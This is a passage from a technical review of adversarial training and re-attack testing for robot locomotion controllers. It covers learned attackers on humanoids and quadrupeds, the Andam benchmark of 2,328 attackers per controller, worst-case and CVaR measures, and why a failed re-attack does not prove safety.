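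According to the published dimensions, the attacker outputs a separate value for each joint and each ground height, so it can change individual points on the map rather than only stretching or shifting the whole map. In the walking task, it has 423 outputs per control step. Shi and colleagues had doubted that reinforcement learning could train an attacker with 208 outputs. Zhang and colleagues' attacker learned to topple robots, but the map may not have contributed much, since their attack on the whole-body task worked without the map.

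The attacker also receives information that the controller lacks, such as the robot's true speed, its mass and the friction of the ground.

### When to attack

Most learned attackers interfere at every control step. Zhang and colleagues added one more output, a switch $b_t$ that is 1 when the attacker interferes and 0 when it doesn't. With a sensor error $\delta_{s,t}$ and an action error $\delta_{a,t}$, the robot executes

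$$a_t=\pi(s_t+b_t\,\delta_{s,t})+b_t\,\delta_{a,t}.$$

At first they give the attacker a fixed budget of $N_a$ attacked steps per run:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R_{\text{att}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=0}^{T}b_t\le N_a$$

PPO has no direct way to enforce a limit on a whole run, so they replace the limit with a price $\lambda$ for each attacked step:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\text{att}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda b_t\big)\Big]$$

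This is again an ordinary learning problem. Interfering at a given moment is worthwhile only if it raises the attacker's expected future reward by more than $\lambda$, so increasing $\lambda$ has the same general effect as reducing the budget.

The attacker's reward depends only on how unstable the robot is:

$$R_{\text{att}}=\mathbb{1}_{\text{fall}}+0.5(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2)+0.1(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+0.5\,v_z^2$$

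Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_p$ are the body's roll and pitch angles, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are their rates of change, and $v_z$ is the body's vertical speed. A fall earns 1 point and each attacked step subtracts 0.1, so ten attacked steps, or a fifth of a second at 50 control steps per second, cancel the reward for the fall.

Unlike the budget, the penalty for each attack doesn't cap the number of attacks in a run. The attacker learned to interfere often on difficult stretches and hardly at all on easy ones. The share of attacked steps rose with the difficulty of the terrain and was higher for dancing than for walking. When the robot moved from flat ground to stairs, the attacker waited until the robot was about to climb, then toppled it with a few attacks.

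Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of smoothness penalty as Shi and colleagues, but it has less effect here because the switch can still turn a full-sized error on or off from one step to the next.

### Why constant attacks make a controller cautious

The switch is mainly meant to benefit the controller. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant attack is easy to detect and makes the controller too conservative, because the attack continues whether the robot is vulnerable or stable. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and the robot is in real danger for only 50 of them, as it lifts a foot onto a stair. With a constant attacker, 95% of the interference falls on the other 950 steps. The controller can improve its score by walking stiffly all the time, which makes it slower and less accurate on easy ground and does little to help it on the stair. A timed attacker concentrates on the 50 dangerous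 steps and leaves the rest of the run close to normal practice.

To test this, they trained walking controllers against constant and timed attackers at each of four strengths. As the attacks got stronger, the controllers trained against constant attacks lost more reward than those trained against timed ones. The constant-attack controllers also declined more than controllers trained with domain randomization when tested without disturbances. This supports the claim about caution. The claim that constant attacks leave the weakness in place has less support, since testing it would require attacking both kinds of controller afresh and comparing how often they fell.

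Raising the attack penalty $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 made attacks rarer and improved the whole-body controller. Above 0.1, attacks became too rare for the controller to learn much from them, and its performance dropped.

A timed attacker chooses when to interfere, and it also interferes less often than a constant one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker that interfered just as rarely but at random moments, so the benefit might come partly from more undisturbed practice. Shi and colleagues had got good results on their quadruped simply by leaving the attacker out of 95% of the runs.

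### The alternating algorithm

The training procedure is as follows.

1. Start with a trained controller and an attacker with random weights.
2. Run the two networks together in the simulator. Record the states, what each network did and the reward each received.
3. Update the attacker on this data. Leave the controller's weights alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attacker has had 100 updates.
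5. Run the two networks together again and record the same data.
6. Update the controller on its own actions and rewards. Leave the attacker's weights alone.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the controller has had 100 updates.
8. Return to step 2, and continue for the planned number of rounds.

The number of rounds is unclear. The settings list 6,000 "total iterations" for walking and 10,000 for whole-body control. If these are rounds, each walking network had 600,000 updates. If they are single updates of either network, there were 30 rounds for walking and 50 for whole-body control.

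The attacker gets a hundred updates per turn, compared with one in most of RobustRLlib's ATLA settings. Shi and colleagues' quadruped attacker needed 240 updates to settle, but the attacker here keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. It also keeps its tendencies from those rounds, so longer turns don't replace a test against a new attacker.

### An attacker with its own reward

Zhang and colleagues also worried that the attacker might stay weak. They cite earlier analyses in which an attacker with a zero-sum reward was not guaranteed to keep improving during training. If the attacker stays weak, the controller overfits to it, much as Vinitsky and colleagues' robot learned to lean into a steady wind.

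They therefore gave the attacker its own reward for instability, and trained it to do well by that measure while making the controller do badly by the controller's measure:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \big(V_{\text{att}}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)\big)$$

$V_{\text{att}}$ and $V_{\pi}$ are the attacker's and the controller's expected future rewards from state $s$. In a zero-sum game, $V_{\text{att}}$ would equal $-V_{\pi}$ and the second term would be redundant. With separate rewards, the attacker gains both by making the robot unstable and by disrupting its task.

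The second term may explain why this attacker causes falls. Shi and colleagues found that a quadruped attacker needed a penalty for every step the robot survived, and Zhang and colleagues' reward has no such penalty. But their walking controller earns 0.5 points per step for staying up and as many as 3 for following commands. As long as its total stays positive, a fall raises the attacker's score by stopping the controller from earning more points.

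To optimise the difference, Zhang and colleagues adapt PPO. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an attacker's action divided by its old probability, and let an advantage $A$ measure how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO's usual objective is

$$L(\rho,A)=\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Zhang and colleagues maximise the average of

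$$L(\rho,A_{\text{att}})-L(\rho,A_{\pi}),$$

with one value network to estimate each advantage. They adapted this objective from earlier work on two-player games and say it can guarantee that both values keep moving in the right direction. The guarantee relies on approximating the value functions. The minus sign also undoes PPO's protection in the second term as printed. If an action hurts the controller, making it more likely keeps increasing the objective, even after $\rho$ has passed 1.2.

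The weak-attacker problem is a reasonable concern. But none of the comparisons includes a zero-sum attacker, so it is unknown whether the new objective solved the problem or whether the older objective would have worked as well.

### Survival in simulation

Zhang and colleagues gave random disturbances and the learned attacker the same limits, then measured how often robots survived each. The table shows the average success rates:

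| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with domain randomization | Trained with a timed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned, timed | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

The middle column shows the clearest result in the paper. The humanoid's controller survived random errors 94% of the time but never survived errors of the same size from a learned attacker, even though it had trained with random errors from the same range. Shi and colleagues had found the same contrast with pushes on a simple quadruped controller.

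The zeros are conclusive whether the attacker came from the controller's own training or was new, but the 95.7% is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues don't say which kind of attacker it was, and they never describe training a new one against the finished controller. If it was the old attacker, the 95.7% is no better evidence than the success of Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner against its old blocker.

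Within these limits, an attacker trained without a penalty for attacking would be a harder test than even a new timed attacker. The penalty is only part of the training method, and the attack space allows errors at every step. An unpenalized attacker can therefore copy any timed attack and can also interfere more often. Zhang and colleagues describe the constant attacker as the stronger of the two, but they report survival rates only for the timed one. A full re-attack would include attackers trained with the penalty set to zero.

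In simulations of ordinary walking without disturbances, the hardened controller's average speed error was 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for the controller trained with domain randomization. With random disturbances, the errors were 0.21 and 0.28 m/s. The hardened controller also followed turning commands more closely and leaned less in both conditions. An over-cautious robot would probably have lagged behind its commands, so the attacks do not seem to have made it over-cautious. But as with Shi and colleagues' finetuned controllers, some of the improvement may come from extra training.

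### Stairs, sand and a two-minute dance

On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues compared the two walking controllers on five surfaces. The earlier version of the paper gives these success rates:

| Surface | Domain randomization | Timed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The average rises from 64% to 90%. The retitled version claims a 40% improvement in success rate, which is probably a relative increase like this one, not a rise of 40 percentage points. It also reports more systematic tests, with five groups of ten trials on each surface. The hardened controller succeeded in 84% of trials on stairs 16 cm high and in 90% to 95% on the other surfaces, with little variation between groups. The slopes were 22 degrees, down from 30 in the earlier tests.

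Many of the other controller's falls happened at thin ridges where two surfaces met, which hardly show up on the robot's height map. The hardened controller usually got past them. Training with a distorted map may have taught it to rely less on the map, though the controller trained with domain randomization had also practised with map errors of the same size. This is good evidence that learned attacks can prepare a robot for real ground better than random errors do.

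For the whole-body task, the robot had to follow a 120-second dance. The controller trained with domain randomization accumulated errors and lost its balance after 65 seconds. The hardened controller finished the dance with 32% lower joint tracking error. In the earlier version, the dance lasted 48 seconds, and the controller trained with domain randomization failed after 26. Each comparison appears to come from a single run per controller, so it shows what the hardened controller can do but not how reliably.

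The hardware trials did not include the learned attacker, so they tested the controller only against surfaces that don't respond to its movements.

### Randomly weighted networks instead of a trained attacker

Training an attacker takes time, and some groups have looked for other ways to make humanoids robust. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, still use a network to disturb the robot, but they never train that network. Their robot, TOCABI, is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg.

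Like Pinto and colleagues, they treat an error in the simulator as an extra force, in this case a torque at the joints that varies with the robot's state. Domain randomization can produce only those extra torques that the simulator's settings allow. It can't imitate a springy joint, for example, if the simulator treats joints as rigid. Cha and colleagues therefore add the torque directly:

$$\tau=\tau_{\pi}+\sigma\tanh\big(f_{\phi}(s)\big)$$

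$\tau_{\pi}$ is the torque the controller asks for, and $f_{\phi}$ is a small network whose weights $\phi$ the researchers draw at random at the start of each practice run. The limit $\sigma$ is 50 Nm for joints, with a separate 80 N limit for forces on the body. Half of the simulated robots walk without these disturbances, because the researchers found that the controller needed undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait.

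In a test with 2,048 simulated robots, 99.7% stayed up for 20 seconds with the controller trained in alternation with its attacker, compared with 94.1% with the one trained with domain randomization. When Cha and colleagues widened the range of conditions by 10% and varied the friction as well, the rates fell to 98.4% and 89.5%. They then made the joints springy, a condition not included in any controller's training. At a command of 0.8 m/s, their controller walked at 0.36 m/s and the one trained with domain randomization made no progress. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because the other controller reached only 0.42 m/s even with normal joints. On the real robot, controllers from every training run of the new method crossed a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, while all those trained with domain randomization fell.

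A network that receives the robot's state and outputs disturbances is an untrained attacker if its weights are random. Zhang and colleagues' attacker starts this way. Based on the published settings, Cha and colleagues' controller was exposed to at least 200,000 such networks if each disturbed run drew its own. That is far more variety than any population of trained attackers has offered, but none of the networks was trained to exploit the controller's weaknesses. The tests changed the joints, the ground and the feet without optimising any of them against the controller. They therefore show robustness to errors in the simulator's physics, but not how the controller would perform against an optimised attack. A re-attack could test that with the same network and limits by training $\phi$ instead of drawing it at random.

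### Better resistance to shoves

Two other papers with "adversarial" in their titles use the word differently. In *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the adversary is a network that evaluates whether the robot's forces and momentum resemble those of a reference set. The shove that the paper's humanoid survived 80% of the time was 16.7% stronger than for the best alternative tested. This threshold describes typical shoves, and it would be the same whether the failures in the other 20% of cases were scattered at random or all happened at one point in the stride, where an attacker could aim for them. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a learned attacker by training a humanoid's upper and lower body as each other's adversaries.

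### Estimating the disturbance

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, give the controller an estimate of the force acting on it. The robot's known mass and motor torques predict how its momentum should change. If the momentum changes differently, something else must be acting on the robot. An estimator turns the difference into a disturbance $\hat{\tau}$, which follows the true disturbance $\tau_e$ according to

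$$\frac{d\hat{\tau}}{dt}=K(\tau_e-\hat{\tau}).$$

The controller receives a smoothed version of $\hat{\tau}$ along with its usual inputs. Because the estimate comes from physics instead of training data, it should still work for forces larger than any in training.

Lyu and colleagues trained a G1 controller with forces of up to 40 N and tested it in simulation with forces of up to 60 N on the torso from eight horizontal directions. It kept its speed and heading better than a controller without the estimate, including at 60 N. On the real robot, it walked straighter than that controller with a 4 kg weight in one hand, a heavier load than it had trained with.

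In the torso tests, each force stayed constant for ten seconds, which gives an estimator time to converge. The tests measured speed error and drift, not falls. They show that the controller can handle a force 50% larger than any in training, as long as the force is steady. Constant pushes had also failed to expose the weaknesses of Shi and colleagues' minimal quadruped controller.

An attacker could change the force faster than the estimator can follow. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator responds late to sudden pushes. With their hardware settings, $K=3$ per second and a smoothing filter that cuts off at 1 Hz, the estimate of a force that swings back and forth once a second would have about 30% of the force's true strength and lag it by 0.43 seconds. That lag is nearly half a cycle, so the estimate would point in the opposite direction to the force most of the time. The controller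 trained with delayed estimates and has other sensors, so it may have learned not to rely on the estimates when the force changes rapidly. A new attacker with a 40 N limit would test this better than a constant force of 60 N.

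## A benchmark with 2,328 attackers for each controller

The strength of a re-attack depends on its attackers, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many they trained against their field-tested quadruped controller. In a benchmark published in September 2026, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each controller. Earlier benchmarks typically used between 30 and 200. Andam and colleagues used the simulated robots Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and their attackers altered only the sensor readings. Even so, two of the controllers that had been trained against a learned attacker lost more than 90% of their return.

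### Small errors in every reading

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of attack with a car that steers by GPS. A GPS error doesn't move the car, but it may make the car turn into a wall. In the same way, the attacker changes only what the controller observes, replacing the true state $s$ with a false one, $\tilde{s}$, within a limit of $\epsilon$ on each reading.

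Andam and colleagues kept earlier work's limits of 0.15 for Half-Cheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Their software rescales each reading by its usual spread, so a limit of 0.15 presumably means 15% of a standard deviation.

The score is the return, not whether the robot falls. Half-Cheetah's runs don't end early however badly it moves, so a return near zero means the robot made almost no progress. A strong attack can push the return below zero by making the robot run backwards, as happened in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*.

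### Three ways to train an attacker

The attackers belong to three families. All of them train a network against a frozen controller, but they use the network differently.

Robust SARSA, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced, trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. At every step, the attack searches for the false reading that makes the controller choose the action with the lowest predicted return:

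$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\min_{\|\tilde{s}-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon} Q\big(s_t,\pi(\tilde{s})\big)$$

Robust SARSA is short-sighted because it assumes that no further attacks will follow. Suppose a robot can expect 10 points without further attacks if it goes left and 6 if it goes right, but the left path passes a ditch where one more false reading would reduce its total to 0. Robust SARSA steers the robot right, where it gets 6 points. A better attacker would let it go left and send the false reading at the ditch. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, proved that attacks of this kind can be weaker than the strongest possible attack.

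SA-RL (SA for "state-adversarial") comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. It trains the attacker by reinforcement learning with a zero-sum reward, so the attacker can learn to wait for the ditch. The attacker's network outputs an error for each reading directly, so it has to learn 17 outputs for Half-Cheetah and 111 for Ant.

PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), by Sun and colleagues, divides the work. A learned "director" receives the true state and names a harmful action $\hat{a}_t$ that it wants the controller to take. An "actor", which is a calculation and not a second learner, then finds the false reading that brings the controller's output closest to that action:

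$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\min_{\|\tilde{s}-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\pi(\tilde{s})-\hat{a}_t\big\|^2$$

Half-Cheetah has six motors, so PA-AD's director has six outputs to learn instead of 17. But PA-AD's actor needs the controller's weights, while SA-RL does not. On an undefended Ant, which had a return of 5,687 without attack, SA-RL reduced the return to −872 and PA-AD reduced it to −2,580. On Half-Cheetah, which has far fewer readings than Ant, SA-RL reduced the return slightly more than PA-AD did.

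In theory, the best possible SA-RL network and the best possible director each produce the strongest attack within the limit, but training may not find either.

### Defences that train against a learned attacker

Two defences in the benchmark use alternating training (ATLA). SA-ATLA trains against an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA against a PA-AD attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that alternating training takes twice the usual number of training steps, because the controller and the attacker each need their own. In Andam and colleagues' timings on Half-Cheetah, SA-ATLA took 2.1 times as long as plain PPO, and PA-ATLA 3.9 times as long.

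The controller has the harder task in this training because the attacker receives the true state, while the controller receives only the false one and can't work out the true state from a single reading. The original ATLA work therefore tested controllers with a memory, and added a smoothness penalty that discourages the output from changing when the readings change slightly. On Ant, the lowest return under attack was 33 with alternating training alone, 716 with a memory added, and 3,765 with both the memory and the penalty.

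Sun and colleagues attacked that version with PA-AD under the same limits, and its return on Ant fell from 3,765 to 220. On Half-Cheetah, its return was 5,058 under SA-RL and 2,576 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then trained their own controllers, called PA-ATLA, against PA-AD attackers. The Ant controller kept a return of 2,986 under PA-AD, but the Hopper controller kept 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under the older SA-RL.

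### Collapse under fresh attackers

Andam and colleagues trained both defences again, without a memory or a smoothness penalty, to measure what alternating training achieves alone. They then attacked the finished controllers again, training each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker for 2 million steps, the same number as the controllers.

The table gives the return without attack and the lowest return that any attacker in each family produced:

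| Robot and defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| Half-Cheetah, PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| Hopper, SA-ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker2d, SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |

SA-ATLA's result on Half-Cheetah is the clearest failure. The controller was trained against an SA-RL attacker throughout, yet a new SA-RL attacker with the same limit and no additional options reduced its return from 5,401 to 343.

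PA-ATLA on Walker2d failed differently. It kept 4,701 of its 5,781 points against SA-RL but only 1,624 against Robust SARSA, even though Robust SARSA is the short-sighted family of attacks. Testing with SA-RL alone would have missed most of the loss.

The benchmark covered six defences on each of three robots. Robust SARSA did the most damage in 10 of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. Sun and colleagues had earlier found PA-AD to be the strongest attack in 14 of 16 comparisons on robots of the same kind. The benchmark doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the new software, the shorter training or the wider search for attackers. Even so, one attack family's theoretical advantage is a poor reason to leave the others out of a test.

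Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of 1,000 runs, and the runs vary widely. SA-ATLA scored 222 on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 1,862, so the robot must have walked well in some runs. The averaging can also hide failures, since a controller that scored 4,000 in 80% of its runs and 200 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 4,000.

### Were the defences trained long enough?

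The original ATLA controller for Half-Cheetah, which also had neither a memory nor a smoothness penalty, was more robust. Its return fell 60% under the strongest attack, from 5,417 to 2,170, compared with 94% for Andam and colleagues' version. The two controllers performed almost equally well without an attack, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

Training time is one likely cause. The original controller was trained for 5 million steps, and its developers noted that training with an attacker usually takes longer to converge. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps and left out one recent defence because it did not converge in that time. Using the same number of steps for every method is fair in one sense, but it favours methods that learn quickly. The strength of the attacks may be another cause, since the original controller faced up to about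 230 learned attackers, compared with 2,328 in the benchmark.

Andam and colleagues rewrote all the defences because some of the published code was unreliable. The code for a popular smoothness penalty contained an error that made its search for bad readings almost useless early in training, and later projects had copied the error. Other published programs used different formulas from the papers they accompanied. But a rewritten defence may perform better or worse than its inventors' version, so the scores apply only to their implementation of alternating training. The scores are good evidence that a controller trained this way can appear to work well and still collapse, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen after longer training.

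### Strong settings don't carry over

Every learned attacker depends on settings such as how fast its networks learn. For PA-AD, Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations, made from six learning rates for the director, six for the network that estimates its future reward, and several values for three other settings. They trained an attacker with each combination against each of six defences and listed the strongest 5%, about 22 combinations, for each defence.

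They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two identical lists have a similarity of 1. Two lists of 22 settings that share four have a similarity of 0.1, because 4 of the 40 different settings appear in both. Andam and colleagues found low similarity between the defences' lists, so the settings that produced the most dangerous attackers were mostly different for each controller.

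This matters because researchers often reuse a few settings that worked before. Suppose that only 22 of the 432 settings produce an attacker that can break a new controller. Ten settings chosen at random would include none of those 22 about 59% of the time, and 30 would include none of them 20% of the time. Reusing the best settings from an older controller may be no better than choosing at random. Leaving out a strong attacker can raise the controller's worst score but never lower it, so any error makes the controller look more robust than it is.

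Some of the differences between the lists may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning gives different results from different random starting weights, so a setting may reach the top 5% against one controller by luck. Running the whole search twice against the same controller would show how much two lists differ by chance alone. The practical advice would stay the same, because an attacker that succeeds only with lucky starting weights is also easy to miss in a small search.

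### Worst-case return and CVaR

After training hundreds of attackers, a researcher has hundreds of scores for one controller and needs a way to summarise them. Let $J(\pi,\nu_i)$ be the return of controller $\pi$ under attacker $\nu_i$. The worst-case return is the lowest of these:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_i J(\pi,\nu_i)$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the attackers, starting with those that produce the lowest returns. With 100 attackers and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the average of the five lowest returns. As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst-case return, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary mean.

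The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose two controllers each face 20 attackers. Controller A gets a return of 4,500 against 19 of them and 200 against the last. Controller B gets 3,500 against all 20.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,285 | 3,500 |
| Median | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 3,640 | 3,500 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,350 | 3,500 |
| Worst case | 200 | 3,500 |

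A is better on average, but anyone who finds the one effective attack can defeat it. Andam and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested five controllers with all 432 PA-AD settings. Only one controller had no catastrophic scores. A different controller, which some attackers had defeated completely, ranked first by both mean and median.

The researchers recommend a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. However, CVaR over attackers depends on which attacker settings they chose to try, so the worst 5% of attackers do not represent the worst 5% of what the robot will meet. Adding a thousand useless attackers to the test would raise the CVaR without making the controller safer, because the worst 5% would then include milder attacks. The worst-case return would not change, which makes it easier to compare between studies, but it depends on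 a single attacker and can drop sharply when somebody finds a stronger one.

### Training for robustness without an attacker

Andam and colleagues built the benchmark partly to test their own defence, Advis, short for Adversarial Importance Sampling. It doesn't train an attacker. Instead, it calculates how far false readings could shift the controller's output, using guaranteed bounds, and imagines a version of the controller, $\pi_{\text{wc}}$, that always shifts in the most harmful direction. It then estimates how that version would have performed by reweighting $N$ ordinary practice runs:

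$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R_i$ is the return of run $i$, and the run's weight $w_i$ is large if its actions would be more likely under attack. Training then raises this estimate or narrows its gap to the normal return. The weights can become very large, since a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to nearly 14,000. Andam and colleagues limit this growth by using short stretches of each run and raising the error limit gradually during training.

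The other three defences don't train an attacker either. SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty by itself. Radial applies PPO's objective to a worst-case version of the controller, and WocaR-RL trains an extra network to predict the return under attack. The table shows each defence's return without attack, followed by its worst-case return over all three families:

| Defence | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
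|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

SA-Reg and Radial were trained without an attacker, yet on Half-Cheetah they kept far more of their return than SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA. A smoothness penalty covers every small error in a reading, while training against an attacker covers only the errors that attacker produces. But on Walker2d, SA-Reg and Radial collapsed, and PA-ATLA did better than either. The original ATLA work got its best results by combining an attacker with a smoothness penalty, so the low scores for alternating training alone don't mean that attackers are useless in training.

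Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. Its lead over Radial on Half-Cheetah was only 2%, much less than the spread between runs, but its leads on Hopper and Walker2d were larger. Advis still lost more than half its return on Walker2d under attack, and SA-Reg had a better CVaR on that robot for $\alpha$ above 0.02. Advis was therefore ahead on Walker2d only against the most dangerous attackers.

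Advis's robustness also came with a loss of ordinary performance. Without attack, its return was below that of the best defence by 27% on Hopper, 28% on Walker2d and 16% on Half-Cheetah. Some loss may be unavoidable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a small example with three states in which the controller that does best in normal conditions gets no reward under attack, because false readings make it choose the wrong action every time. A controller that acts at random gets less reward in normal conditions, but attacks don't reduce it because the controller ignores its readings.

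Advis also had some advantages in the comparison. Its inventors ran the test, and Advis had more parts to tune, including three versions of the training objective, none of which was best on every robot. They chose the final controller for each defence by its results against the full set of attackers, then reported those same results, so part of a chosen controller's score may come from facing attackers that happened to train badly. This bias affects all six defences, but probably has the largest effect on those with many versions to choose from. Training another set of attackers after the choice would remove it.

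All the main scores also depend on the limit $\epsilon$. Andam and colleagues repeated the Robust SARSA attacks on Walker2d with larger errors, and Advis's worst return fell from 3,190 at a limit of 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. A designer learns more from such a series, or from Shi and colleagues' smallest toppling force, than from a score at one limit.

### What a thorough re-attack costs

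Attacking the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or nearly a year on one processor core. That averages 1,382 CPU-hours per defence and about 36 minutes per attacker. The total excludes the search for each defence's training settings and the extra attacks Andam and colleagues used to choose between them.

The benchmark's control problems are also small. Its controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units and receive at most 17 readings, while Shi and colleagues' field-tested controller received 341 numbers. If each attacker took as long to train as one of Gleave and colleagues' blockers, about eight hours on four cores, training 2,328 attackers against a single runner would take about 74,500 core-hours.

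Andam and colleagues tested whether a smaller search would be enough by attacking PA-ATLA controllers with Robust SARSA, using 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen settings instead of the full grid of 144. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the grid had, but the larger ones came closer to matching it. A few dozen settings may therefore be enough for a first estimate, though they tested only one family of attackers and one defence.

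Faster simulators would help more. Training 2,328 attackers would take about six and a half days if each trained as quickly as Rudin and colleagues' controller for flat ground, which took about four minutes on one graphics card. A laboratory could wait that long before sending a robot into the field. The search would have to include pushes and commands as well as sensor errors, because only combined disturbances toppled Shi and colleagues' field-tested quadruped.

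## What a failed re-attack does and does not guarantee

When Shi and colleagues attacked their field-tested quadruped controller again with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, the robot stayed upright. This is evidence that the controller is hard to topple, but it isn't proof. The team may have trained a weak attacker, and the robot may meet a disturbance that no attacker could apply.

### A search for one counterexample

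A guarantee would have to cover every disturbance the robot might meet. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, write it in terms of an operational design domain, the conditions under which a robot must work safely. The domain consists of the allowed starting states $\mathcal{X}_0$, the allowed disturbances $\mathcal{D}$ and the failures $\mathcal{F}$, such as falls and collisions. The robot is safe if

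$$\forall x_0\in\mathcal{X}_0,\ \forall k\ge 0,\ \forall d_0,\dots,d_k\in\mathcal{D}:\quad x_k\notin\mathcal{F}.$$

A guarantee of safety would mean that no sequence of allowed disturbances, however long, can take the robot from an allowed start to a failure. A re-attack searches for a sequence that does, and finding one disproves the guarantee. A failed re-attack doesn't prove it, because such a sequence may still exist.

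The same asymmetry applies to probabilities. Let $p(\pi,\nu)$ be the chance that controller $\pi$ falls in a run against attacker $\nu$. If falls are the measure of failure, exploitability is the maximum over all attackers in the attack space $\mathcal{A}$, and any trained attacker $\hat{\nu}$ gives only a lower bound:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi)=\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{A}}p(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ p(\pi,\hat{\nu})$$

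Suppose the best possible attacker would topple a robot in 40% of runs, but three trained attackers topple it in 0%, 3% and 12%. From these results, the researchers know only that exploitability is at least 12%. A fourth attacker could raise that lower bound but not reduce it. Showing that the controller is safe requires an upper bound, which training more attackers doesn't provide.

### Why the robot may still fall

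A re-attack can fail because the attacker was poorly optimised, even if the controller still has weaknesses. For example, a robot might withstand any steady push of 60 N but fall if the push reverses just as a hind foot lands. An attacker that settles early on steady pushes may never try the reversal, so its failure is no evidence that the robot can withstand one. Reusing settings that worked on another controller makes this more likely, because the strongest settings rarely carry over, as Andam and colleagues found.

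Even a better-optimised attacker can't produce disturbances outside its attack space. If a knock shifted a knee encoder on its mount, the controller would receive the wrong knee angle at every step. None of the attackers that Shi and colleagues trained could have produced that error.

The simulator may also model the robot or the ground inaccurately. A simulated floor might have one friction coefficient, while a real foot on wet leaves grips for a moment and then slides. A controller can survive every attack on the simulated floor and still slip on the leaves. An attacker may also win by exploiting an error in the simulator, so a successful attack proves a flaw only in the simulated robot until someone reproduces it on hardware.

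Nguyen and colleagues include the simulator's errors in $\mathcal{D}$, along with wind, contact forces, friction and manufacturing tolerances. $\mathcal{D}$ must then be large enough to contain the errors that matter, but enlarging it makes the safety condition harder to meet. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the feet of a 50-kg robot can resist a steady horizontal push of about 245 N. If the push is stronger, the robot slides whatever its controller does. If $\mathcal{D}$ includes every conceivable disturbance, no controller will meet the condition.

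### A thousand trials without a fall

Random testing does give an upper bound, but on a different quantity. Suppose a robot falls with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

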